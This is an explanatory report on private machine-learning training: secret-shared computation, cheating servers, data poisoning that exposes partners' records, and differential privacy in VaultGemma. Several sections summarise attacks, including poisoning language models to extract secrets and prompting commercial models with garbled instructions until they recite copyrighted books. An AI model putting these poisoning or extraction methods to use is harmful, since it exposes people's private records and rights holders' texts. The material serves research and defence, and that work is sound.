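Comparisons take a lot of computation and communication because a share reveals nothing about whether the secret number is positive or negative. To compute the sign, the servers convert their shares into shares of the number's binary digits, then run a circuit of logical operations on those digits, exchanging messages several times. Most neural networks make comparisons constantly. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, takes a comparison and a multiplication each time.

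The sigmoid function involves an exponential and a division, and neither can be computed directly on shares. Jagielski and colleagues describe a crude substitute with three straight lines. It is 0 for scores below −½, 1 for scores above ½, and the score plus ½ in between, which takes two comparisons and two multiplications. More accurate methods approximate e^x as (1 + x/256)^256 by squaring eight times. To divide by a number d, they start with a guess y for 1/d and improve it about ten times by replacing it with y(2 − dy). Each of these multiplications needs the result of the one before it, so network delays add up.

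Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To compute it, the servers have to find the largest score by repeated comparison, calculate an exponential for every entry, and divide. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use softmax in every layer to set how much each word draws on the others. When Xie and colleagues measured a training step built from general-purpose approximations, softmax and two other non-linear functions accounted for nearly all the communication. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work on an ordinary computer, accounted for only 9% of the communication, partly because most of the model's weights were public.

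### From small networks to a language model

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) was the first privacy-preserving system for training neural networks, and it also handled linear and logistic regression. The data owners distribute their records between two servers that they trust not to collude. Distance between the servers seriously slowed early systems of this kind. *QUOTIENT* (2019) cites a time of more than 4,277 hours, about six months, for training a three-layer network over a wide-area connection with earlier techniques. Its own method was over 50 times faster than the best two-party system of the day, largely because it adapted training to very low-precision numbers.

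The banks that spoke to Zheng and colleagues did not want to rely on their competitors' good behaviour, so Helen protects each organisation even if all the others cheat. To make this practical, it trains only linear models. Each organisation condenses its records into summaries whose size depends on the number of features, and only these summaries enter the cryptographic computation. For four organisations with 100,000 records each and 90 features, training took less than three hours. Zheng and colleagues estimated that the usual step-by-step method, run under a general protocol of similar strength, would have taken three months.

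CrypTen, a general framework published in 2021, provides ready-made MPC versions of the functions neural networks use, and later researchers have built on it. *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) used MPC to train a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images. The network reached 99.2% accuracy in 3.5 hours, and this accuracy was within 0.2% of that of the same network trained in the ordinary way.

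Small medical models are now practical. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a system in which three dedicated servers train a network on measurements of individual cells, and the institutions that own the data only supply secret shares of it. Training took about 20 minutes on a fast local network and 45 minutes when the researchers cut the bandwidth to a fifth. In a separate test, a model trained this way estimated the percentage of leukaemia cells in a sample with an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a model trained in the ordinary way.

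The largest model in these experiments is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights. Xie and colleagues, citing *SecP-Tuning* (2025), report that adjusting all of these weights under MPC for one classification task took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of communication. They instead leave the public weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small add-on with about 131,000 weights, in 2.5 hours and with 3.9 terabytes of communication. Their two servers each had a powerful graphics processor and a fast connection. Over a simulated long-distance connection, training the adapter took 27.7 hours.

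The 2.5-hour run used a training set of 32 short texts. Each of its 150 steps processed the whole set, took about a minute and required 25.9 gigabytes of communication. In the same month, Wang and colleagues judged that secure training does not scale to modern Transformers. To tell buyers how much a seller's data would improve a large model, they estimated the improvement instead of training under MPC. VeilTune shows that one can train part of a Transformer under MPC, but a bank with millions of transactions would still have to choose a much simpler model.

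### The cost of a small network

Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, timed secure training of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has 79,510 weights, though the main text gives the figure as about 90,000. Two servers running CrypTen took 6.5 seconds to process one batch of 500 images without DP noise.

At that rate, one pass through the 60,000 training images takes 120 batches, or 13 minutes, and training usually needs many passes. Capano and colleagues say that this kind of secure training can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training, which would finish the same pass in about a second at that ratio. Their servers were modest cloud machines in the same city. Messages between them were delayed by 27.6 milliseconds, which is long for a local network, so better equipment would narrow the gap.

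Much of this overhead comes from calculating gradients on shares. In federated learning, each owner calculates gradients from its own records on its own computers, and cryptography is needed only to add up the results. Capano and colleagues found that secure training on servers was up to 30 times slower than this approach. But in standard federated learning the participants see the model and the combined updates throughout training, whereas secure training on servers can keep both hidden.

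### Servers that cheat

VeilTune and CrypTen assume semi-honest servers, as most research on secure training does. The usual justification is that an established company would not risk its reputation by cheating, but Jagielski and colleagues argue that it may not be risking much. In the multiplication above, server 2 could use 35 as its share of the product instead of 30. The result would become 47, and server 1 could not detect the change. Server 2 has no access to the numbers it is multiplying, but it can track which step of training it is carrying out. Jagielski and colleagues show that well-placed errors of this kind can corrupt a model or make it reveal exact training examples, with essentially no risk of discovery.

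Maliciously secure protocols use authentication codes to prevent a server from changing values undetected. For every secret x, the servers also hold shares of x·Δ, where Δ is a random key that no server knows in full. A server that secretly adds 5 to x would also have to add 5·Δ to the code, and it can only guess that amount. The servers check the codes before they reveal any result, and stop if something doesn't match. They have to carry the codes through every multiplication, so the triples used for multiplication need codes too.

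The overhead of protecting against cheating servers depends on how many of them might cheat. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two general two-party protocols on the task of checking how well a network resists altered inputs. Protection against a malicious party increased the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the overhead of protocols that withstand a malicious majority at about ten times that of protocols with weaker guarantees.

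Much of the work is preparation. Capano and colleagues found that, with one maliciously secure two-party protocol, each party needed 64.5 megabytes of communication to prepare for a single square root. Protection adds much less overhead with three servers, at most one of which deviates from the protocol. When they used such a protocol to generate random noise, malicious security added at most 19% to the running time over a long-distance connection. On a local network, it increased the running time by more than half for one type of noise, though generating that noise still took about a tenth of a second.

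Hospitals that can find three independent operators may therefore get malicious security with tolerable overhead. Two rival banks that run the only two servers must accept more overhead or trust each other to follow the protocol. Neither arrangement stops a participant from supplying false records, an attack known as poisoning, which is covered in a later section.

### What each party sees

If the number of colluding servers stays within the threshold, the parties see the following:

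| | Computing servers | Other data owners | Recipient of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner's records | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, apart from what the weights reveal |
| Gradients during training | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Finished weights | Hidden | Hidden, unless they are recipients | Visible |
| Amount of data, layout of the model, number of steps | Visible | Usually agreed in advance | Usually known |

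One party can hold several roles. In Helen, every organisation supplies data, takes part in the computation and receives the model, so it sees everything in the last column. With two servers, the threshold is usually one, and if both operators pool their shares, they recover all the records and the model.

Hiding the gradients matters because they can reveal the records almost exactly. Suppose the servers revealed the logistic regression gradient for a patient aged 63 with two previous hospital admissions, and the model's error was −0.4. The gradient would be −25.2 for age, −0.8 for admissions and −0.4 for the constant. Anyone who saw it could divide the first two numbers by the third and get 63 and 2. Averaging gradients over a batch makes this harder, but attackers can sometimes still reconstruct training examples using a technique called gradient inversion.

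Other intermediate values can reveal the model. In VeilTune, a company trains its adapter on a customer's data, and neither wants the other to see what it owns. Xie and colleagues examined earlier protocols that hide the data from the company but show the customer some intermediate values. With those values from a single training step on 32 examples, a customer could build a copy that agreed with the company's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. VeilTune therefore reveals nothing to the customer during training.

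The servers still learn some facts about the data. VeilTune makes the length of every text public, which nearly halves the communication because the servers do not have to process padding. A hospital might consider the length of a patient's notes sensitive. It could pad all notes to the same length, but training would then require more communication.

### Releasing the weights or answering queries

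When training ends, the servers hold shares of the finished weights, and the owners must decide what to do with them. They can combine the shares and give the weights to the recipients, who can then run the model at normal speed on their own computers. The recipients can also examine the model for as long as they like, and the owners cannot take it back.

Alternatively, the owners can keep the model permanently split into shares. A doctor who wants a prediction splits the patient's details between the servers, which run the model on shares and return only the answer. Every prediction needs the servers' cooperation, so an owner that runs one of them can refuse. The owners can also limit the number of queries, or return "high risk" instead of an exact probability. A later section covers private queries to a hosted model.

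Hiding the weights does not keep the training data secret, because the model's answers depend on that data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, and a membership inference attack can use that difference without access to the weights. Capano and colleagues cite research in which access to a model's internals improved such attacks by at most 7%. Limiting queries and simplifying answers make attacks harder, but they don't provide a guarantee like DP's.

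### The same model, with the same leaks

If the hospitals pooled their records on one computer and trained the same model there with the same fixed-point arithmetic, they would get the same weights as the servers do, or weights with the same probability distribution if training involves random choices. MPC guarantees this because the servers compute the function the hospitals agreed on, which is to train the model on all their records.

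Suppose an attacker gets the weights and runs a program on them to guess whether a certain patient was in the training data. If the program is right 70% of the time about models trained on pooled records, it is also right 70% of the time about models trained under MPC, because the weights are the same in both cases. Secret sharing no longer protects the weights once the servers reveal them. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who sees only the model's answers to queries.

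The servers use less precise arithmetic than ordinary training does, so they produce slightly different weights. VeilTune's accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training. The difference in weights may make an attack slightly more or less effective, but the rounding errors are not designed to hide any one person's record and provide no differential privacy guarantee.

VeilTune's security proof permits these leaks because the simulator for the company receives the finished adapter and has to fake only the messages the company saw during training. Xie and colleagues exclude attacks on the released adapter from their analysis.

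The simplest linear model has no features and predicts the average for everyone, so it reveals as much as the average of two salaries did. If two hospitals train a model with 90 weights, each can get up to 90 equations about the other's data. Many possible datasets usually satisfy those equations, but fewer do when the other hospital's dataset is smaller.

Exact training is reasonable when the owners would have been willing to give the recipients a model trained on pooled data. This may be true of the banks. Each bank would use the model internally, under secrecy rules that already cover its own customers. A linear model with 90 weights trained on 400,000 records, as in Helen's test, has little room to memorise individuals, although a customer with extreme values could still shift a weight noticeably. Learning that someone's record was in the training data would also reveal little, since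 all of a bank's customers appear in its records, whereas for a model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic it would reveal a diagnosis.

Releasing a model trained without DP noise is harder to justify when the model is large and was trained on few records, especially if strangers will be able to use it. VeilTune's adapter has about 4,000 weights for each of its 32 training examples, so it could memorise a good deal about them. If those examples were patients' notes, the hospital that supplied them could reasonably object to releasing the adapter, however secure the training had been. The hospital could ask for DP noise during training, which the servers can add under the same protocol, but each batch would then take much longer than the 6.5 seconds that Capano and colleagues measured without it.

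## A participant who poisons the data to expose the others

Suppose two hospitals train a joint model with MPC, and someone at hospital B wants to know whether a certain person is one of hospital A's patients. A maliciously secure protocol stops B from tampering with the computation, but B still chooses which records to contribute. B can poison those records so that the finished model reveals more about A's, as Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022). Earlier research had mostly studied poisoning as a way to make a model misbehave. The attacker in *Truth Serum* contributes its data once, follows the protocol exactly, and afterwards only queries the model.

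### Why the protocol allows it

An MPC protocol counts as secure if it is as safe as handing all the data to an incorruptible outsider. Hospital B could give that outsider false records, and the outsider would train the model on them and return the result. The definition therefore allows B to learn from the real protocol whatever it could learn this way. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) point out in *SafeNet* that the definition does not account for data owners who supply poisoned data.

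This freedom does little harm when the function is simple. Tramèr and colleagues mention the classic problem of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. Either can lie about their wealth, but still learns only a single yes or no. A neural network has no such obvious limit on what it reveals, and each participant's data affects what it reveals about everyone else's.

If the protocol assumes semi-honest parties, a participant that runs one of the servers can also supply honest data but alter the computation. Jagielski and colleagues described covert attacks of this kind in 2025 and found that partners who check the finished model's accuracy would probably not notice them.

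### Making one record decide a vote

The attack is easiest to follow with a nearest-neighbour classifier, on which Tramèr and colleagues prove that it always works. This kind of classifier labels a new record by majority vote among the k most similar training records. Suppose k is 5 and the labels are "high risk" and "low risk". B knows the target's record and its true label, high risk, but not whether A has it. B contributes four copies of the record, two labelled high risk and two low risk, and a fifth record, labelled low risk, that differs very slightly from the target's. After training, B queries the classifier with the target's record.

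If A has the record, the five nearest neighbours are the real record and B's four copies, and they vote three to two for high risk. If A doesn't have it, the fifth neighbour is B's slightly different record, and the vote is three to two for low risk. B can therefore tell with certainty whether the target is in A's data, as long as none of A's other records is closer to the target than B's fifth record.

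Without poisoning, B might have learned nothing. A record in the middle of a large cluster of records with the same label does not affect any of the classifier's answers, so nobody could detect it from those answers better than by chance.

B might instead have added many correctly labelled copies of the target, hoping that the model would memorise it. The classifier would then predict "high risk" whether or not A had the record, making the two cases harder to tell apart. B needs the real record to change the model's behaviour as much as possible.

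A single record rarely has such a clear effect on a neural network, partly because training is random. But earlier research had found that membership inference works best on outliers, because a network does much better on an unusual example if that example was in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues therefore turn an ordinary target into an outlier by adding copies of it that all have the same wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is also in the data, it noticeably weakens the copies' effect on the network.

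One example is a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, a network's confidence that the photograph showed a ship was between 99.99% and 100% if the photograph was in the training data, and between 99.98% and 100% if not. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% with the original in the training data and 0% to 2.4% without it. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training data. The wrong label has to be the same on every copy. When the copies had different wrong labels, the network spread its confidence over many classes, and the attack did worse than with no poisoning.

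### Experiments with photographs, census records and text

Tramèr and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They picked 250 photographs at random as targets and trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the set. To judge whether a network was trained on a target, the attacker compared the network's confidence on that photograph with the confidence of "shadow" models, which the attacker had trained with and without it.

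The table gives the main results. A false-positive rate of 0.1% means the attacker wrongly identifies one in a thousand outsiders as members.

| Attacker's aim | Poisoned data | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a given photograph, at 0.1% false positives | 8 mislabelled copies | 7% of members found | 59% of members found |
| Infer gender from a model trained on census records, at 0.1% false positives | 16 mislabelled records | 1% of women found | 30% of women found |
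| Guess a six-digit secret in a language model's training text | 64 sentences | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |
| Detect any of the other party's photographs, finding half of them | half of all training data | 24% false positives | 3% false positives |

Eight copies made up about 0.03% of a network's training data. Attacking all 250 targets at once took up to 4,000 mislabelled photographs and lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to 88%, a drop that partners might attribute to ordinary variation.

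Poisoning increases the risk most for people with unremarkable records. For the 5% of photographs hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1%, which is no better than chance, to 43%. For the 5% easiest to detect, the rate was already 73%, and poisoning made little difference. The attack also works without the exact record. When the attacker had only a similar photograph, often of the same object from another angle, the detection rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

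The secret-guessing result depends on a stronger assumption, that the attacker can choose the text preceding the secret, as someone who designs a form might. The researchers trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, into which they had inserted a passage followed by a random six-digit number. To get down to 230 guesses, the attacker had to choose that passage and also insert 64 copies of it followed by zeros. When the attacker could not choose the passage, the insertions reduced the typical number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5, instead of 16.

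The last row is closest to the case of two hospitals. Each party had 12,500 photographs, and the attacker gave all of its own the same label. This cut the attacker's false-positive rate from 24% to 3% when it identified half of the other party's training photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share it identified rose only from 9% to 16%.

The later paper *Chameleon* (2023) considers an attacker who sees only the model's chosen label and not its confidence. Against such a model, adding mislabelled copies reduced the detection rate to 0% at a 1% false-positive rate. In the ship example, the network would probably give the wrong label after 16 wrong copies whether or not it had seen the original, so the label would not reveal whether the original was in the training data. *Chameleon* then describes an adaptive poisoning strategy that makes the attack much more successful, so hiding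 the confidence is not a reliable defence.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) attacks larger language models, with up to 13 billion weights. The attacker knows only the form in which a secret appears, such as a sentence that gives someone's Social Security number. The attacker contributes text that lowers the probability the model gives to other numbers in that place, while the victim's record raises the probability of the true number. In one test on a small model, 100 such texts raised the model's probability of producing the right number from 0.3% to 44%. Across the language models tested, this method exposed up to 86% of the targeted secrets.

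### What differential privacy guarantees on poisoned data

DP limits all of these attacks, because its guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including poisoned ones. B's false records are in both the dataset with the target and the one without, so they don't affect the bound. Under pure DP, the share of members an attacker finds is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. At ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds at most 0.74% of members, however much of the data it controls. Finding 59% would require an ε of at least 6.4.

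Poisoning also weakens a common argument for choosing a large epsilon, that known attacks reveal much less than the bound allows. An audit that tests ordinary records in unpoisoned data may find little leakage, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that a participant can bring those records close to the worst case by poisoning the data.

Their own experiments did not include training with DP. They tried a less demanding defense, capping the loss of each training example (a measure of how wrong the model is about it) without adding noise. A moderate cap largely stopped the attack on single photographs, but ordinary membership inference still worked almost as well, and the attack with half of the data was unaffected. A much tighter cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but the network's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning still made the attack up to three times as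 successful.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested DP-SGD, the standard method of training with DP. It stopped their models from producing the secrets directly. But they report that, at noise levels that left the model useful, they could still recover secrets by measuring the model's loss on a list of candidates and looking for one with a much lower loss than slightly altered versions of it.

The DP guarantee still holds under this attack, because it covers every possible way of using the model. If a random nine-digit number appears in only one record and epsilon is 8, the chance that a single guess is right is at most about three in a million, plus delta. But if the attacker has narrowed the number down to 100 candidates, the bound at epsilon 8 no longer limits the chance of a correct guess. The bound is also weaker if the secret appears in several records. An organisation that relies on DP against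 such attacks therefore needs a small epsilon and a privacy unit that covers every copy of the secret.

### Separate models and input checks

SafeNet, built by Chaudhari and colleagues, keeps each participant's data out of the others' models. Each participant trains a model on its own records, using its own computers, then splits the model and some test records into shares for the servers. The servers discard any model that does badly on the combined test records. To answer a query, they run the remaining models on shares and return the label with the most votes.

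The researchers mainly wanted to prevent backdoors, which make a model give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a certain mark. In one test, 20 owners trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. With ordinary MPC training, poisoned data from a single owner could make the model misread every marked 1 the researchers tested. The attack failed completely against SafeNet, even when nine owners had poisoned data.

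SafeNet also makes the *Truth Serum* attack harder, because B can't turn A's patient into an outlier in a model that isn't trained on B's records. But voting alone does not guarantee privacy. Suppose there are three hospitals, and B expects C's model to predict "high risk". B can supply a model that predicts "low risk", so that the prediction from A's model decides the vote and B learns it from the result.

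SafeNet can prevent this by adding Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the number of votes for each label. Each answer then satisfies DP, with all of one owner's data as the privacy unit. With 20 owners and ε = 1, the noise gives the wrong winner about 1% of the time when the vote is 15 to 5, and about 28% of the time when it is 11 to 9. If the ε values are simply added, 100 answers would bring the total to 100.

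Because owners train locally, SafeNet was 39 times faster for one network than training a single model on everyone's data with the same four-server protocol. Predictions are slower, at 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5 for that network, because the servers have to run every owner's model. Accuracy also drops if the owners' data differ greatly. SafeNet needs most owners to be honest, so it can't help two hospitals that suspect each other.

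Checking the inputs helps only partly. The usual methods of cleaning a dataset need access to the records, which MPC hides. The servers can run some checks on shares, for example that every age is plausible, but a genuine photograph with the wrong label would pass. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such checks and voting schemes stop some poisoning attacks but not all.

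One proposed defence is to find the culprit afterwards. The organisations that offer the finished model keep a secret-shared record of its training. When a user reports a wrong prediction, an MPC protocol uses this record to work out which data owner's data contributed most to the error. This could deter a participant who wants to corrupt the model. It is less useful against someone who wants to find out whose records are in the data, because that attack may never lead to a report.

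### Secrets about a whole dataset

Hospital B may want to learn about hospital A's patients as a group, such as what share have low incomes or a certain disease, more than about any one patient. Companies have similar secrets about their customers and sales. Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko showed in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) that a participant can sometimes learn such facts without supplying false data. They assume that the attacker uses honest data because a poisoned model might perform badly, and the attacker could then lose its partner's trust.

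The attacker trains about 100 shadow models on its own records combined with imitations of the partner's records. A third of the imitated records have the trait for half of the models, and two thirds have it for the other half. The attacker sends all the shadow models the same set of up to 1,000 queries and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups of models apart by their answers. It then sends the same queries to the real model and runs the classifier on the answers.

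In most of the tests on census and patient records, each party contributed 2,000 records, and guessing would have been right half the time. For a model that predicted education from census data, the attacker identified the partner's income split 98% of the time. For a model that predicted hospital stays, the attacker was right 75% of the time about how many patients had a high number of medical claims, but only 61% of the time about gender.

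Leaving the sensitive column out of the training data lowered these rates only to 96%, 71% and 59%. Other columns, such as occupation and working hours, still contain much of the same information. A party that joins an existing group is especially exposed, because the others can compare the models from before and after it joined.

Poisoning makes this attack much stronger. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) describes an attacker who supplies about a tenth of the training data and sees only the labels the model predicts. The attacker's records all have the trait and carry the same label, so the model learns to associate the two. This association is weaker when more of the honest records have the trait, because they dilute the attacker's records.

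In this invented example, a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. The partner has 900 patients and the attacker contributes 100 false records. Of the partner's patients with the trait, 40% return.

| | If 30% of the partner's patients have the trait | If 70% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's patients with the trait | 270 | 630 |
| Of these, patients who return | 108 | 252 |
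| Attacker's records, all with the trait and labelled "returns" | 100 | 100 |
| "Returns" among all records with the trait | 208 of 370 (56%) | 352 of 730 (48%) |
| Model's prediction for such a patient | returns | does not return |

One query would reveal which split is true. Real models are less exact, so the attacker queries many patients whose outcome is uncertain and uses shadow models to interpret the answers. In tests on census records and emails from the energy company Enron, Chase and colleagues identified the right split more than 90% of the time. One target was the share of emails with a negative tone, which they inferred from a spam filter whose data had no column for tone. The attack also worked on a random column unrelated to the model's task, where an earlier attack that had access to the model's weights but used no poisoning did little better than chance.

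### Why neither method hides these totals, and what might

If the model reveals the share of patients with a trait, MPC does not hide it, because the model is the agreed output. Record-level DP hides whether any one patient has the trait, but researchers use it so that they can still learn about groups. If hospital A has 10,000 patients, changing the share from 30% to 70% changes 4,000 records. At epsilon 1 per record, DP allows the probability of producing a given model to differ between these two cases by a factor of up to e^4000, which is no limit in practice.

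A larger privacy unit would protect such totals. If the unit is one owner's whole dataset, the output can depend only slightly on whether A's patients are mostly rich or mostly poor. Chaudhari and colleagues make this argument for SafeNet's noisy votes. But Zhang and colleagues note that extending record-level DP to an owner's whole dataset means increasing the noise in proportion to the number of records in it, which was 2,000 in their tests. As with the Boston employers, this is practical only when there are many owners and none contributes much of the result. Adding participants also helps even without DP, because the attacker has more trouble telling which of them has the trait.

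A hospital that knows which proportion in its data it wants to hide can also leave out records until that proportion matches a public figure, such as the national average, so that the model reveals only that figure. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, tested this on a language model trained for medical calculations, and the model's accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

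*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), by the same four researchers, had shown that language models leak such totals too. In 2026 they tried adjusting a model after training so that its output shows a chosen ratio. One of their models was trained on conversations between patients and doctors. An attacker could estimate the share of women in the training data to within 3.5 percentage points on average by counting the men and women in the conversations the model generated.

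After the researchers adjusted the model towards an even split, those estimates were off by 14 to 17 points, no better than always guessing 50%. The quality of the model's medical answers hardly changed. But another attack, based on how often the model used certain words, was still off by only 7 to 8 points. The method also hides only the totals that someone has thought to protect. Huang and colleagues mention theoretical frameworks for protecting the properties of a whole dataset, but say none has a practical version for machine learning yet.

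## VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy

The attackers in the last section all took part in the training, but outsiders can also extract training text from large language models just by sending prompts. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion weights, trained from the start with DP to limit such leaks. Google already held all the text, so it had no need for MPC. The risk came from the finished model, which anyone can download and prompt as often as they like.

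### What ordinary language models reveal

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. If it has memorised a passage, it can continue that passage word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for training-data extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50.

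Language models can reproduce personal details in the same way. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. When given the text that preceded each one in the original document, the version with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest version, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7%.

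An attacker may not need to know the preceding text. In an experiment reported in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent a blank email header 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included emails from Enron. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from those emails. The researchers checked the addresses against the training data, because models also make up addresses that look real.

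Commercial models' safeguards against this do not always work. In the summer of 2025, Ahmed and colleagues asked four models to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so, and the researchers recovered 76.8% of the book almost word for word from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers had tried 258 garbled versions of the instruction. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

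Those results are not typical, since most of the researchers' attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation between books in models with public weights. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, some of them completely, and little of others. Famous books appear on the web in many copies and quotations, which probably explains much of the difference.

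Repetition also makes membership inference easier. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this on OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer publishes the training text and the order in which the model processed it. They repeated the last stage of training with some documents inserted, choosing one document from each of 7,814 similar pairs by a coin flip. They then compared the new model with the developer's own, which had processed the same text apart from the insertions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they could identify the following shares of the inserted scientific papers:

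| Copies in the training text | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers identified | 6% | 14% | 41% | 79% |

The figures for two or more copies are rough because each is based on about 100 papers. No real attacker has such a perfect comparison model, but a model the developer had trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest known membership inference attacks. The attack beat guessing, but not by much when the model had processed each text only once. They also found no correlation between how easily an attacker can identify a text as training data and how easily the attacker can extract it, so a developer can't conclude that a model won't recite its training text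 just because a membership attack on it is weak.

Developers can filter personal details out of the training text, as Subramani and colleagues recommend and as Google did for VaultGemma. But a filter removes only the details it detects, while DP limits the influence of every piece of text, whether or not anyone has noticed that it is sensitive.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network with DP. It changes how the computer chooses each batch of examples and averages their gradients:

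1. Choose the batch at random, including each example with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ·C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
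5. Divide by the expected batch size and use the result to update the weights.

Here is an invented example with two weights, three examples and C = 1:

| | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Example 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Example 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum | (3.3, 2.4) | | (0.9, 0.2) |

Suppose σ is 0.614, as in VaultGemma, and the two random draws are 0.5 and −0.7. The noisy sum is then (1.4, −0.5). Because there are so few examples, the noise is large enough to reverse the sign of the second entry, so the second weight moves in the wrong direction.

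Clipping limits the sensitivity of the summed gradients, so adding or removing any one example, however unusual, changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1. But clipping alone does not hide the example. The patient in the section on encrypted training had a gradient of (−25.2, −0.8, −0.4), from which anyone could work out an age of 63 and two hospital admissions. Clipping it to length 1 gives about (−0.999, −0.032, −0.016), but the first two entries are still 63 and 2 times the third. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 to each entry makes those ratios useless.

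The clinics in the first section used Laplace noise for their single count. Laplace noise works poorly for a model because its scale depends on the sum of the sizes of the changes in all entries. For a gradient with a billion entries, that sum can be more than 30,000 times the gradient's length. The scale of Gaussian noise depends only on the length, but the guarantee has a positive delta, so it is weaker than pure DP.

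### VaultGemma's guarantee

Google gives the settings in the model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025):

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | about 1 billion |
| Training text | 13 trillion tokens |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Epsilon | at most 2.0 |
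| Delta | at most 1.1 in ten billion |

The random choice of batches contributes substantially to this guarantee. The training text is divided into roughly 13 billion sequences, so a given sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. Over 100,000 steps, it appears in about four batches.

An attacker who knows all the other training data and sees every update might try to determine whether one sequence was in the data. If the attacker also knew which four batches the sequence would have joined, they could be right about 95% of the time despite noise of this size. Without that knowledge, they have to look for the sequence's small effect on four of 100,000 noisy updates, and are right at most about 52% of the time.

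An epsilon of 2 would allow an attacker's belief to rise from 50% to 88%. This is much higher than 52% because epsilon has to cover rare runs as well as typical ones. In a few runs, the noise will happen to point strongly towards the sequence, giving the attacker good reason to be confident.

To calculate the overall epsilon, Google had to combine the guarantees of all 100,000 steps, which is called privacy accounting. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the usual analysis of one step as a game. An attacker who knows both neighbouring datasets, the sampling rate and the noise scale sees one update and must decide which dataset produced it. Google's accounting software calculates the probability of each size of privacy loss in one step, then works out the distribution of the total loss. Adding the epsilons of the steps would give a total too large to be useful, since even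 0.001 per step would come to 100.

The privacy accounting assumes that the attacker sees every update, so the guarantee also covers the published weights and, as with any differentially private output, whatever people later do with them.

### Why the batches are so large

The noise that DP-SGD adds to the sum of the gradients does not depend on the batch size, but the last step divides the noisy sum by that size. For VaultGemma, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping length, and the batch size is 517,989. The noise in each weight's average gradient therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.2 millionths of the clipping length.

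The noise added to each weight is small, but the gradient is also spread over a billion weights. If the gradient had the full clipping length and all its entries were equal, each would be about 32 millionths of that length. Over all the weights, the noise has a length of about 4% of the clipping length. The true average gradient is usually much shorter than the clipping length, because different texts pull the weights in different directions, so the noise is usually much more than 4% of the true average.

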